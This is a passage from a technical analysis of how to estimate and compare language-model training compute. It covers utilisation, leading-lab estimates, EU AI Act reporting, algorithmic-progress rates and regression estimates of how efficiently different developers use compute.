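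Developers report chip-hours less often, so the first count can seldom be checked against the second. For the three models that have both, utilisation works out at about 48% of the chips' peak for Falcon 180B, 32% for Apertus and 25% for Soofi S. An outsider who assumed 40% for all three when estimating compute from chip-hours would have been about 17% too low for Falcon, 27% too high for Apertus and 60% too high for Soofi S.

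Developers usually report their own token counts, and few outsiders can check them. Soofi S is again an exception, because Droste and colleagues have put the logs of the full pretraining run online. Anyone can calculate the token count by multiplying the number of training steps by the tokens used in each, about 25 million. Training logs also help show that a team trained its model itself. In January 2026, after a rival accused the Korean company Upstage of deriving Solar Open from a Chinese model, Upstage defended itself by publicly presenting its training records.

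### Estimating the leading labs

The national projects are, on the whole, more open about compute than the labs people compare them with. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish neither parameter counts nor token counts for their current closed models, so outsiders have to infer the compute from reports about data centres, remarks about cost, or the models' price and serving speed.

Analysts sometimes estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, based on how much compute other developers needed for similar results. Epoch AI's database has included such estimates. They may be adequate for tracking the industry as a whole, but they are useless for measuring a lab's efficiency, because they assume that the lab gets as much from its compute as other developers do. If an analyst used one in the formula for the compute-equivalent gap, the lab would appear as efficient as the others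 regardless of its actual efficiency.

The evidence on Anthropic suggests that outsiders overestimate training compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He adds that public estimates have typically been too high. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier correction, which a commentator added to an article after Anthropic got in touch to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

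Vladimir Nesov, an outsider, has described in detail how such an estimate can go wrong. In a LessWrong thread that backslashN (2026) began in *backslashN's Shortform*, Nesov explains an earlier guess of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the first pretraining of the Claude Opus 4 series. Nesov had assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter. After Kaplan's post, Nesov lowered these to 450 billion and 60, partly by assuming that Anthropic's chips run less efficiently when serving customers. The simple formula gives 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the first pair of assumptions and 7.3 × 10²⁵ for the second. Both pairs were meant to be consistent with what was known about Anthropic's prices and profit margins, so an estimate based on that evidence could be off by at least a factor of four.

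Overestimating a leading lab's training compute makes the lab look less efficient than it is. Suppose a national model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the leading lab's model scores higher by an amount that would normally take 100 times as much compute. If outsiders believe the lab used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 50 times as much as the national project, compute appears to account for most of the difference in score, and the compute-equivalent gap seems to be 100/50, or 2. If the lab really used 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only 12.5 times as much, the gap is 100/12.5, or 8, and the national project's shortfall is four times what it seemed.

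This assumes that the slope comes from reliable data. If analysts estimate it from the same inflated figures, the slope will be too flat, which pushes the gap back up. How much of the first error this cancels depends on how many of the models used to estimate the slope have inflated figures.

Kaplan's statement is also limited as evidence, because it gives a ceiling for most models and no figure for any one of them. Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic is also not a neutral party. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, the company has argued since June 2026 that the compute threshold for regulating large developers should be lowered to 10²⁵ FLOP, and the disclosure supports that argument. However, a false statement would be risky for a company that has agreed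 to admit outside evaluators, and there is no obvious reason to doubt this one. For a Claude model known to be under the ceiling, putting 10²⁶ into the formula still gives the smallest gap consistent with the scores.

This evidence concerns only one company, so it does not justify lowering every lab's figure. The safest reference points for national models are leading open-weight models whose developers state their token counts, such as DeepSeek-V3.

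### What the final run leaves out

All the figures so far count the run that produced the finished model, and sometimes only its pretraining, but exclude earlier experiments. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested design changes on models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, and found a combination that made training 30–40% more efficient. That gain helps Apertus perform better for its compute, but the 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP total excludes the compute used in those tests.

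Much of the experimenting for Soofi S happened at Nvidia. The team adopted the architecture of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano unchanged and refers readers to Nvidia's reports for the tests behind it. Reusing a codified method was a sensible way to save compute, but the 5.1 × 10²³ FLOP figure leaves out Nvidia's earlier work, which nobody has counted.

Spending figures suggest how large the omission can be. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the information company Thomson Reuters built for legal, tax and journalistic work. The final training run cost less than $450,000, about 1% of the roughly $40 million spent on development as a whole, including staff, experts and suppliers, but much of the rest went on research and engineering that the company can reuse.

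A leading lab spends far more. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, mostly on research and development, with less than a third going to serve customers. The research share includes both training runs and experiments, so it doesn't show how much went to each. But it fits Kaplan's view that compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research even though single runs are smaller than outsiders thought. What labs' unequal budgets for experiments imply about their skill is a separate question from how to count the final run.

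Abandoned stretches of training seem to matter less, at least in the two projects that report them. Droste and colleagues ran a last stage of 0.30 trillion tokens on Soofi S and discarded it because it brought no clear improvement; including it would add 1.1% to the total. The Apertus team tried a faster 8-bit format partway through training its smaller, 8-billion-parameter model. Speed rose by about 26%, but after 300 billion tokens, or 2% of the run, the loss had risen substantially and the team went back to 16 bits. Projects that had to restart from the beginning would have lost far more compute and have less reason to report it.

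Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to count because the simple formula doesn't fit it. The model first generates answers, at about two operations per parameter per token, and then learns from them at the usual six. If the developer generates four tokens for each one it trains on, the total is about 14 operations per parameter per training token instead of six. Developers rarely publish the figures needed to calculate this.

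Even a correct total would mislead, since an operation spent on reinforcement learning can raise scores far more than one spent on pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1, had almost the same pretraining loss, according to figures in 机器之心, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-4o scored 127. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* puts the reasoning training for a version of o1 at probably less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Adding it to the total would barely change the denominator, while the score rose by 15.5 points. (Some of that rise comes from o1's longer answers.)

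Reinforcement learning's share of training compute has since grown. When Epoch AI wrote, compute for reasoning training was rising about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four to five times a year. Growth that fast must slow once reasoning training takes up most of the compute budget, but by then total training compute will not mean what it did in 2024. According to backslashN, Anthropic has clarified that its 10²⁶ ceiling covers this later training too. The figures for Apertus and Soofi S cover only pretraining, so they are not directly comparable with that ceiling.

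Developers also use compute to prepare the training text, for instance by having other models filter, translate or rephrase it. DatologyAI does all three, but its figure of 1.8 × 10²² FLOP is exactly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so it doesn't include the compute used for preparation.

### Models built on someone else's base

A compute count omits the most when a project starts from a foreign model. Researchers in Abu Dhabi made K2 Think, a reasoning model released in 2025, by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Alibaba reported training Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 32B base model. If an analyst counted only the compute used in Abu Dhabi, K2 Think would look extraordinarily efficient. The researchers later switched to K2-V2, a base model they had trained themselves.

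A proper account adds up the compute used in each training stage, giving the stage's parameters and tokens and who carried it out. The total is the right figure for comparing the finished model with others. To judge the national team, an analyst has to compare the adapted model with its base and ask what the team achieved with the added compute.

The Thomson model is an example, although it is a private project. It started from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, which has 17 billion active parameters. If Alibaba trained that model on 36 trillion tokens, the number it gave for the earlier Qwen3, the base took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Chen and colleagues put their own training at about 4.6 × 10²³, an eighth as much. With that training, the average score on their tests rose from 73.0% to 78.5%. Many of these tests cover the legal and tax work they were training the model for, and its coding score fell from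 43.9% to 39.9%. Such a gain reflects skill at adapting a model to a purpose, which is useful but different from skill at pretraining one.

Where the base model's developer hasn't published a token count, the total training compute is only a lower bound. This affects Sarvam-M, an earlier Indian model built on Mistral Small from France, but not Sarvam 105B, which the company trained from scratch. South Korea's government makes training from scratch a condition of support. In January 2026 it dropped the internet company Naver from its national model programme because Naver's entry used an image-processing component whose weights came from Alibaba's Qwen.

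### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act is the nearest thing to a common reporting standard. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation of the compute used for training, for example in FLOP, the training time and the energy consumed. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission. No model in the table reaches that level.

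The Act is of limited help in comparing models because it doesn't oblige anyone to publish the compute figure. Providers only have to give the documentation to the authorities on request. Providers of open-source models below the systemic-risk level are exempt from this part of the documentation. The developers of Apertus and many of the other open national models could therefore have withheld their compute figures.

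The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 define what to count. Providers can use either the hardware method or the six-operations formula, and their estimates should be accurate to within 30%. The cumulative total includes pretraining, later training, and the compute the provider uses to generate synthetic training data. A figure that followed these rules would be more complete than most of those in the table.

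Chen and colleagues show what such reporting can look like in a breakdown for the Act. They list compute by stage, arrive at totals of about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP and 88,000 B200 chip-hours, and check the result against the six-operations formula. Because the breakdown gives both totals, readers can divide one by the other and find that the chips would have had to run at about 65% of the B200's 16-bit peak, far more than Soofi S achieved on the same chip. The FLOP total is probably too high unless much of the work ran in an 8-bit format.

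The guidelines also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one, with its own duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original figure is unknown and can't be estimated, the limit is a third of 10²³ FLOP for a base model without systemic risk. Assuming Qwen3.5 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, the limit for the Thomson model would be about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well above the 4.6 × 10²³ that its developers used. Without a usable estimate for Qwen3.5, the limit would be 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, and the developers would have used about fourteen times that amount.

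## Adjusting for release date: effective compute and algorithmic progress

Anson Ho's 2026 review for Epoch AI gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, which were trained in 2020 and 2025 with about the same amount of compute. The later model scores much higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Comparing them by raw FLOP, without adjusting for release date, would show a large compute-equivalent gap between OpenAI in 2020 and OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI's staff had learned a good deal in those five years, but so had everyone else, and a competent newcomer in 2025 could also have trained a far better model than GPT-3 with the same compute.

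The same problem arises when a national model and a leading one were released in different years. An analyst has to remove the effect of release date before attributing any of the gap to the developers.

### The adjustment

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by an efficiency factor for better algorithms and data. If methods improve by a factor *g* each year, a model that used *C* FLOP and came out *t* years after some starting date has an effective compute of

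*C*_eff = *C* × *g*^*t*

With *g* at 3, a 2026 model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has as much effective compute as a 2024 model trained with 9 × 10²⁴.

To adjust the compute-equivalent gap *M* between a leading model A and a national model B, an analyst divides it by the efficiency gained between their release dates:

*M*_adjusted = *M* / *g*^(*t*_A − *t*_B)

In the earlier example, where model A scored 55% and model B 46% at equal compute, the raw gap was a factor of 3.3. If model A came out a year after model B, a threefold yearly gain reduces the gap to 1.1, leaving almost nothing to explain. If model B came out a year later, the exponent is negative and the gap grows to 9.8, because B's developer scored lower despite having newer methods available. National models are more often the later release, so the adjustment usually makes them look less efficient.

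*g* should include only algorithmic progress that developers in general could use. An improvement that a leading lab keeps to itself is part of the gap. The release date is also only a rough guide to the methods a team had available, since most of the training recipe is fixed before pretraining begins. With *g* at 3, a project that takes a year longer than usual to release its finished model would look three times less efficient than it was.

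### Estimating the yearly gain

No one can observe *g* directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to productivity, which economists calculate as the growth in output that labour and capital don't explain. Analysts of AI similarly estimate how much of the improvement comes from extra compute and attribute the rest to better software, so any error in the estimated effect of compute also makes *g* wrong.

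The usual starting point is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with their losses on three standard collections of text. Their method builds on an established formula for how the loss *L* falls as a model gets more parameters *N* and more training tokens *D*:

*L* = *L*₀ + *p*/*N*^α + *q*/*D*^β

Here *L*₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, and *p*, *q*, α and β are constants. The team assumed that parameters and tokens each became more effective by a fixed percentage every year, and estimated the percentages that best fit the data. Because compute is about 6*ND*, the growth rates for parameters and tokens add up to the growth rate of effective compute. Effective compute doubled every 8.4 months (95% range 4.5 to 14.3 months), or grew by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which later writers tend to round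 to 3.

Compounded from 2014 to 2023, this trend implies a 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues were cautious about that number because they had not seen even a 10,000-fold gain anywhere in their data, and they suspected that some innovations work only at certain scales. Their method also could not separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training text.

Ho and a different set of co-authors returned to the question in their 2025 *Rosetta Stone* paper, using pooled benchmark scores instead of loss. Ho and colleagues relate a model's capability to its training compute *F* by

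capability = *k* ln(*F*) + *b*

where *k* is the slope and *b* is the quality of the methods. They took *k* from the three generations of Llama models mentioned earlier. Models within a generation differ in size but share a recipe, so compute should account for the differences in capability between them. The average slope was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain in efficiency is exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

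This result depends heavily on the slope. Taken separately, the three Llama generations give gains of about 5, 4 and 20 times a year, with confidence intervals running from 1 to 50. The team was suspicious of the 20-fold gain, which comes from Llama 3.1, but had no strong reason to leave it out. Other methods in the same paper give gains of 2.7 to 20 times a year. In one of them, the team looked for later models that reached the same capability with less compute. The median gain was about 10 times a year, but individual results ranged from 2 to 400.

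An analyst should take the slope and the yearly gain from the same estimate, because the slope also determines the compute-equivalent gap. A flatter slope makes both the gap and the yearly gain larger, and the two changes partly cancel when the leading model is newer. For the slope of 0.789 used earlier, the time trend from the same regression is a better match than a gain of 6 or 10 times a year.

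Comparing individual models over short periods can give badly wrong estimates of algorithmic progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. If that gain repeated every month, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. The obvious explanation for the gap is a difference in efficiency between the two companies, rather than a month of progress. The estimate can also depend heavily on the performance threshold. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the compute needed to classify images with 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, but at 88% accuracy it halved every 0.67 months.

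*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that works on risks from advanced AI, estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls, which is the rate most relevant to followers. It fits a line to models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of capability with less compute than any earlier model, and finds that compute requirements fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, replied that this result is largely due to Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Many people believe that their developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily reach the same level with less. If so, the MIRI rate is too high for adjusting a compute-equivalent gap, because it counts a leading developer's waste as progress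 that a national project should have matched.

The lowest estimate comes from controlled experiments. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using published recipes and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Efficiency rose by a factor of 1.57 a year from the oldest combination to the newest. Any national team can use public recipes and datasets, so this is the most direct measure of shared progress. But no run exceeded 10¹⁹ FLOP, tens of thousands of times less than Soofi S used, and the benchmarks were easy. Patel and Han expect some innovations to help more at larger scale.

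Ho's review for Epoch AI covers several of these studies, whose uncertainty ranges together span 1.1 to 300 times a year. The studies capture little of the progress in post-training because developers publish so little about it. Ho's own guess, including post-training, is around 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b implies 2 to 5 times a year. The table shows how some of these rates change a comparison.

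| Basis of the yearly gain | *g* | Adjustment for six months | Adjustment for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published recipes, small experiments | 1.57 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Loss of 231 models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 7.2 |
| Pooled benchmarks, average Llama slope | 6 | 2.4 | 36 |
| Best guess in the 2026 review | 10 | 3.2 | 100 |
| Top of that review's 80% range | 50 | 7.1 | 2,500 |

When the models' release dates are two years apart, the choice of *g* affects the result more than almost anything else in the calculation. A national model that matched a two-year-old leading model at equal compute would have an adjusted gap of 2.5 or 100, depending on which study's estimate of *g* the analyst uses.

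The rate of algorithmic progress may also have changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. More compute could account for some of the speedup, but a rate estimated from models before 2024 may be too low for current models.

### Assuming that all labs are equally good

In the 2024 model, efficiency depends only on the date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that under this assumption, Anthropic could not have better algorithms than xAI in the same year, nor could xAI have better ones than university researchers. The assumption is especially problematic for judging national projects, because it excludes the differences that the compute-equivalent gap is supposed to measure.

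Differences in skill between labs can be correlated with compute, because a lab chooses the size of a training run after seeing how well its methods work in smaller tests. Such a correlation biases the regression rather than just adding noise. If better labs also train on more data, the estimated effect of scale includes some of the effect of their skill, so the slope is too steep and the yearly gain too low. The opposite happens if better labs use less data because they can stay ahead without more.

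Whitfill simulated both cases, using the real dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression estimate was 16.5% a year when the correlation between quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much the simulated labs differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

The 2024 study may have overstated the rate of progress ninefold. The rate has β in its denominator, and the study estimated β at about 0.04, whereas experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the methods fixed give about 0.37. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, a gain of 2.7 times a year would shrink to about 12% a year, and release dates would hardly matter.

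Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass, because the studies differ in many other ways. Ho concedes in the Epoch AI review that the objection could be devastating for the 2024 paper. Still, a rate as low as 12% is hard to reconcile with GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, which came from the same company and used similar amounts of compute. It is also well below the 57% a year that Patel and Han measured in controlled runs, where labs' choices of budget could not bias the result.

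For national projects, the more worrying case is a positive correlation between compute and staff skill. The labs with the most compute probably have some of the most skilled staff. The regression would then overestimate the effect of compute and underestimate the yearly gain. The first error would make a national model's low score look like a shortage of compute, and the second would set too low a standard for a model released late. Both would hide a lack of know-how. Giving each developer its own term in the regression, as Mertens and colleagues do, removes lasting differences between labs, but it doesn't correct these errors if a lab's methods improve as its budget grows.

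The *Rosetta Stone* method avoids part of the problem because it estimates the slope from models that share a developer and a recipe, but it still compares different labs when it calculates how fast methods improve.

### Gains that depend on scale

A gain of 10 times a year also implies, rather implausibly, that DeepSeek-V3's methods are about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that the differences between the two designs can account for that. Better training data probably explains some of the gain, and some may come from innovations that save more compute in larger training runs.

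Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain from its components. They trained small versions of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, and removed improvements one at a time, including newer activation functions, normalisation methods and optimisers. Most improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested, including the switch to Transformers from an older design called the LSTM, improved it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenizers brought the total to about 76, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

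The team then tested whether the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs changes with compute. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, while a Transformer can compare all the tokens in a passage directly. The team trained both at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29 times as much to match a better Transformer.

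In the fitted curves, the avoidable part of the loss falls in proportion to *C*^−0.093 for the Transformer and *C*^−0.067 for the LSTM. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. A Transformer without the main improvements made after 2017 had an exponent of −0.089, close to the modern one's −0.093, so those improvements save about the same proportion of compute at any size.

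Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers increases compute efficiency by a factor of 352. Another factor of 3.7 comes from Chinchilla scaling, the 2022 discovery that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. The remaining innovations contribute a factor of 2.6, which brings the total gain to a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 times a year since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the total.

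So most of the historical gain may come from two innovations that became more valuable as training runs grew. The evidence is suggestive but thin. The largest experiments used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers at least four orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals ranging from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning Transformers than LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) quotes a total of 21,400 from the same research, more than six times the current figure, and compares it with a gain of 155 if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

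Scale-dependence also means that *g* has no single value. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the one before. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers, which implies no yearly progress. National projects and leading labs all use Transformers or close relatives, so a rate measured against LSTMs could greatly exaggerate the improvement in methods between two recent models.

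### Why a small training run can look inefficient

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example of scale-dependence, in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* is training compute. When *T* is below *A*, better algorithms do not raise capability, so even a developer with excellent researchers would gain nothing from their algorithmic ideas until it trained with more compute.

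A milder version can still distort a comparison. A new recipe might double efficiency at 10²³ FLOP, with the gain doubling for each tenfold increase in compute, so that it reaches a factor of eight at 10²⁵. If a national team uses the recipe at the smaller scale and a leading lab uses it with equal skill at the larger one, an analyst who relies on a slope from older models would find a compute-equivalent gap of 4, due entirely to the difference in scale. A slope estimated from models that use the new recipe would be steeper and would correctly show no gap. The slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated rose slightly over time, which fits this prediction, but the rise was not statistically significant.

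The size of the effect today is unclear. Every serious developer already uses Transformers and knows about Chinchilla scaling, so the two innovations behind most of the historical gain can't explain much of the difference between a national model and a leading one. Mixture-of-experts designs are a more likely explanation. Forethought cites one study that puts their advantage over ordinary Transformers at 7 times at 10²² FLOP and another that puts it at 20 times at 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but in both studies the advantage grows with compute. Reinforcement learning may also work poorly in models below a certain size, though nobody has measured how its efficiency changes with scale.

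Some innovations seem instead to favor small training runs. Forethought mentions research in which filtering the training text helped small runs but became a disadvantage with enough compute. That would make a small national model look more efficient than it should.

Algorithmic progress does seem to extend to models of the size that governments pay for. The *Rosetta Stone* paper includes a rough check of how capability rose over time among models with similar compute. Near 10²⁴ FLOP, about the size of several national models, capability rose by around 0.3 units a year, equivalent to a sixfold gain in efficiency at the average Llama slope. Each estimate rests on only a handful of models, and Ho and colleagues say they lack the data to test whether the rate depends on scale.

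A small budget can also limit what a team learns. An innovation that helps mainly at large scale may show little benefit in the tests a national project can afford. The Chinchilla correction may be an example. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests it came so late partly because the mistake made little difference until training runs were very large. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress in general as a by-product of investment in compute. If they are right, national projects depend on larger labs to fund most of the progress they use, and receive only what those labs publish or otherwise reveal.

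These problems are best limited by comparing models that are close in both release date and compute. The two models compared earlier, the July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, came out eleven days apart, so even a tenfold yearly gain would change the gap between them by only 7%. Their compute was almost equal, so scale-dependence hardly affects the result. For a national model released a year after a leading model and trained with a hundredth of its compute, the same rate would change the gap tenfold, before any adjustment for scale.

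## How much developers differ at equal compute

Comparing two models doesn't show whether one developer is more skilled or just had a better run with that model, even if the models match in release date and compute. Telling these apart requires data on many models from many developers. Mertens and colleagues, whose slope the earlier calculations used, have come closest to doing this, but none of their estimates is for a national project.

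### The regression

The 809 models date from October 2022 to March 2025. Most scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face tested open-weight models under uniform settings. Another 87 models come from a leaderboard run by the makers of MMLU-Pro, which includes some scores that model developers reported themselves. Token counts come from papers and model pages, except for 16 models whose sizes and token counts are estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI.

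The regression splits each model's score, corrected for guessing, into five parts:

logit(*y*) = constant + *b* log₁₀(*C*) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

All models released in the same period share a period effect, and all models from one developer share a developer effect. The model effect is whatever remains. Ten major developers each have their own effect. The other developers fall into three groups by the average compute of their models, and the group with the least compute is the baseline. Each effect converts into a compute factor just as a logit difference between two models does.

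The effect for the last period is 0.692, which means that a developer in late 2022 or 2023 needed about 7.5 times as much compute for a given score as one in late 2024 or early 2025. Measured between the midpoints of the two periods, that is about 3.4 times a year. But the effect for the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024, is almost the same at 0.702. Taken literally, these estimates imply that methods improved sharply around the end of 2023 and then not at all, which is hard to believe. The regression is therefore a poor guide to how much to adjust for a difference of a few months in release date.

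### Developer effects

All ten major developers got more from their compute than the small developers did. The table gives their compute factors relative to the baseline group. The ranges, which the paper does not report, are calculated from its coefficients and standard errors, with the slope held at 0.789.

| Developer | Compute factor | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6–8 |
| Meta | 4.8 | 1.0–23 |
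| Google | 6.2 | 2.0–19 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7.0 | 2.3–22 |
| Anthropic | 8.7 | 0.2–380 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2–550 |
| xAI | 13 | 0.2–950 |
| 01.AI | 23 | 9–57 |
| Microsoft | 60 | 37–99 |
| Nvidia | 61 | 41–92 |

The data can't rule out that each of DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI is no more efficient than the small developers. The ranges for the three closed labs are wide mainly because their models used far more compute than the baseline group's, so a small change in the regression's slope greatly changes their predicted scores.

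The ranges for Microsoft and Nvidia are probably too narrow. Giving each developer its own effect in a regression forces the effects of that developer's models to sum to zero, and the standard errors are calculated from these sums. As a result, differences among Nvidia's own models hardly widen its range.

The choice of developers also favors established ones. Seven of the ten qualified partly because at least one of their models had scored above 30% after correction for guessing, and the other three because they had released well-known, high-performing models. A developer whose models all scored poorly could not have had its own effect estimated. Mertens and colleagues report that adding IBM, Mistral or Tencent makes little difference, but those are also established developers.

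A more serious problem is that the factors change with model size. In the full sample, Microsoft is about 27 times as compute-efficient as DeepSeek. The ratio is about 20 when the regression covers only the smaller half of the major developers' models, and 1.3 when it covers only the larger half. Nvidia ranks first in the full sample but last among large models, where the coefficients put it about 22,000 times behind Meta, the next lowest. No real difference in skill could be that large. The estimate presumably arises because the sample has very few large Nvidia models and a flat slope inflates every gap.

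A developer's compute efficiency relative to others seems to vary with the scale of the training run. Mixture-of-experts designs, for instance, seem to save more compute in larger runs, so a lab that was unusually good at them would have a bigger advantage at that scale, even with the same staff.

Some of the compute figures are doubtful even for open models. Mertens and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches the six-operations formula applied to all 671 billion of its parameters. Using only the 37 billion active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eighteenth as much. If they counted other mixture-of-experts models the same way, they underrate developers who rely on that design, and DeepSeek's last place may be partly due to overcounted compute.

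The error goes the other way for Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which the study uses to show how far compute requirements have fallen. In early 2023, the smallest major-developer model to score 15% after correction for guessing was Google's Flan-UL2, trained with 10^23.1 FLOP. Minitron later reached the same score with 10^21.4 FLOP, a fiftieth as much. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining the remainder on about 94 billion tokens, and the study's figure matches the retraining alone. Training the larger model on 8 trillion tokens had already taken about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than Flan-UL2 used.

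Mertens and colleagues define a developer's advantage, which they call its "secret sauce", broadly enough to include high-quality datasets and teacher models (stronger models that help train weaker ones) as well as good engineering. Microsoft's factor of 60 is probably due in large part to its small Phi models, which learned largely from text written by bigger models. A national team with equally skilled engineers but no access to such text would get a lower factor.

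### How much compute explains at the frontier

The study's best-known result is that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues took the top models of the first and last periods, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, and divided each model's score among the parts of the regression. Compute's share was 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if contributions are measured relative to a model trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so a different baseline would give different shares.

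The change from one model to the other doesn't depend on a starting point. The logit rose by 2.5. Extra compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the two developers 0.3, while model effects subtracted 1.3. On these figures, compute more than explains the rise, and GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards.

This result depends heavily on the study's compute estimate for GPT-4.5, 10^27.6 (about 4 × 10²⁷) FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Even 100,000 chips running for 165 days at their full 16-bit speed would have performed only about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations. At 40% utilisation, the total would be between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 7 to 32 times less than the study's figure. In a separate count by Epoch AI, the first model estimated to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released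 in the same month as GPT-4.5.

If only the lower figures are changed, extra compute contributes 1.7 to 2.2 of the 2.5 (68–88%), and much of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency disappears. Using the slope for large models, 0.467, reduces the share to 40–52%, though that slope may be too flat. Compute is still the largest single factor in most of these versions, but the result is much less certain than the headline suggests.

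Mertens and colleagues tested how much their results depended on outside estimates by removing the 16 models with figures from LifeArchitect.AI and repeating the analysis with the other 793. Scale was still the main source of progress at the frontier. But the check can't confirm the effects for closed labs, because it removes the models those effects depend on, and it doesn't address the treatment of mixture-of-experts models.

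That treatment greatly affects the result for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reports 75.9% on MMLU-Pro, which puts the model 1.8 logits above Llama 2 70B. Extra compute explains about 80% of that difference using the study's compute figure, but only about 25% when compute is counted from active parameters alone, or 35% with the steepest slope in the study. Better methods and data therefore seem to have mattered more than scale for this model. A national project would have more reason to worry about know-how than the 80–90% figure implies.

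Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, a choice that has also become more important since their data ended. When they included these models, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest driver. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning training lets a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute.

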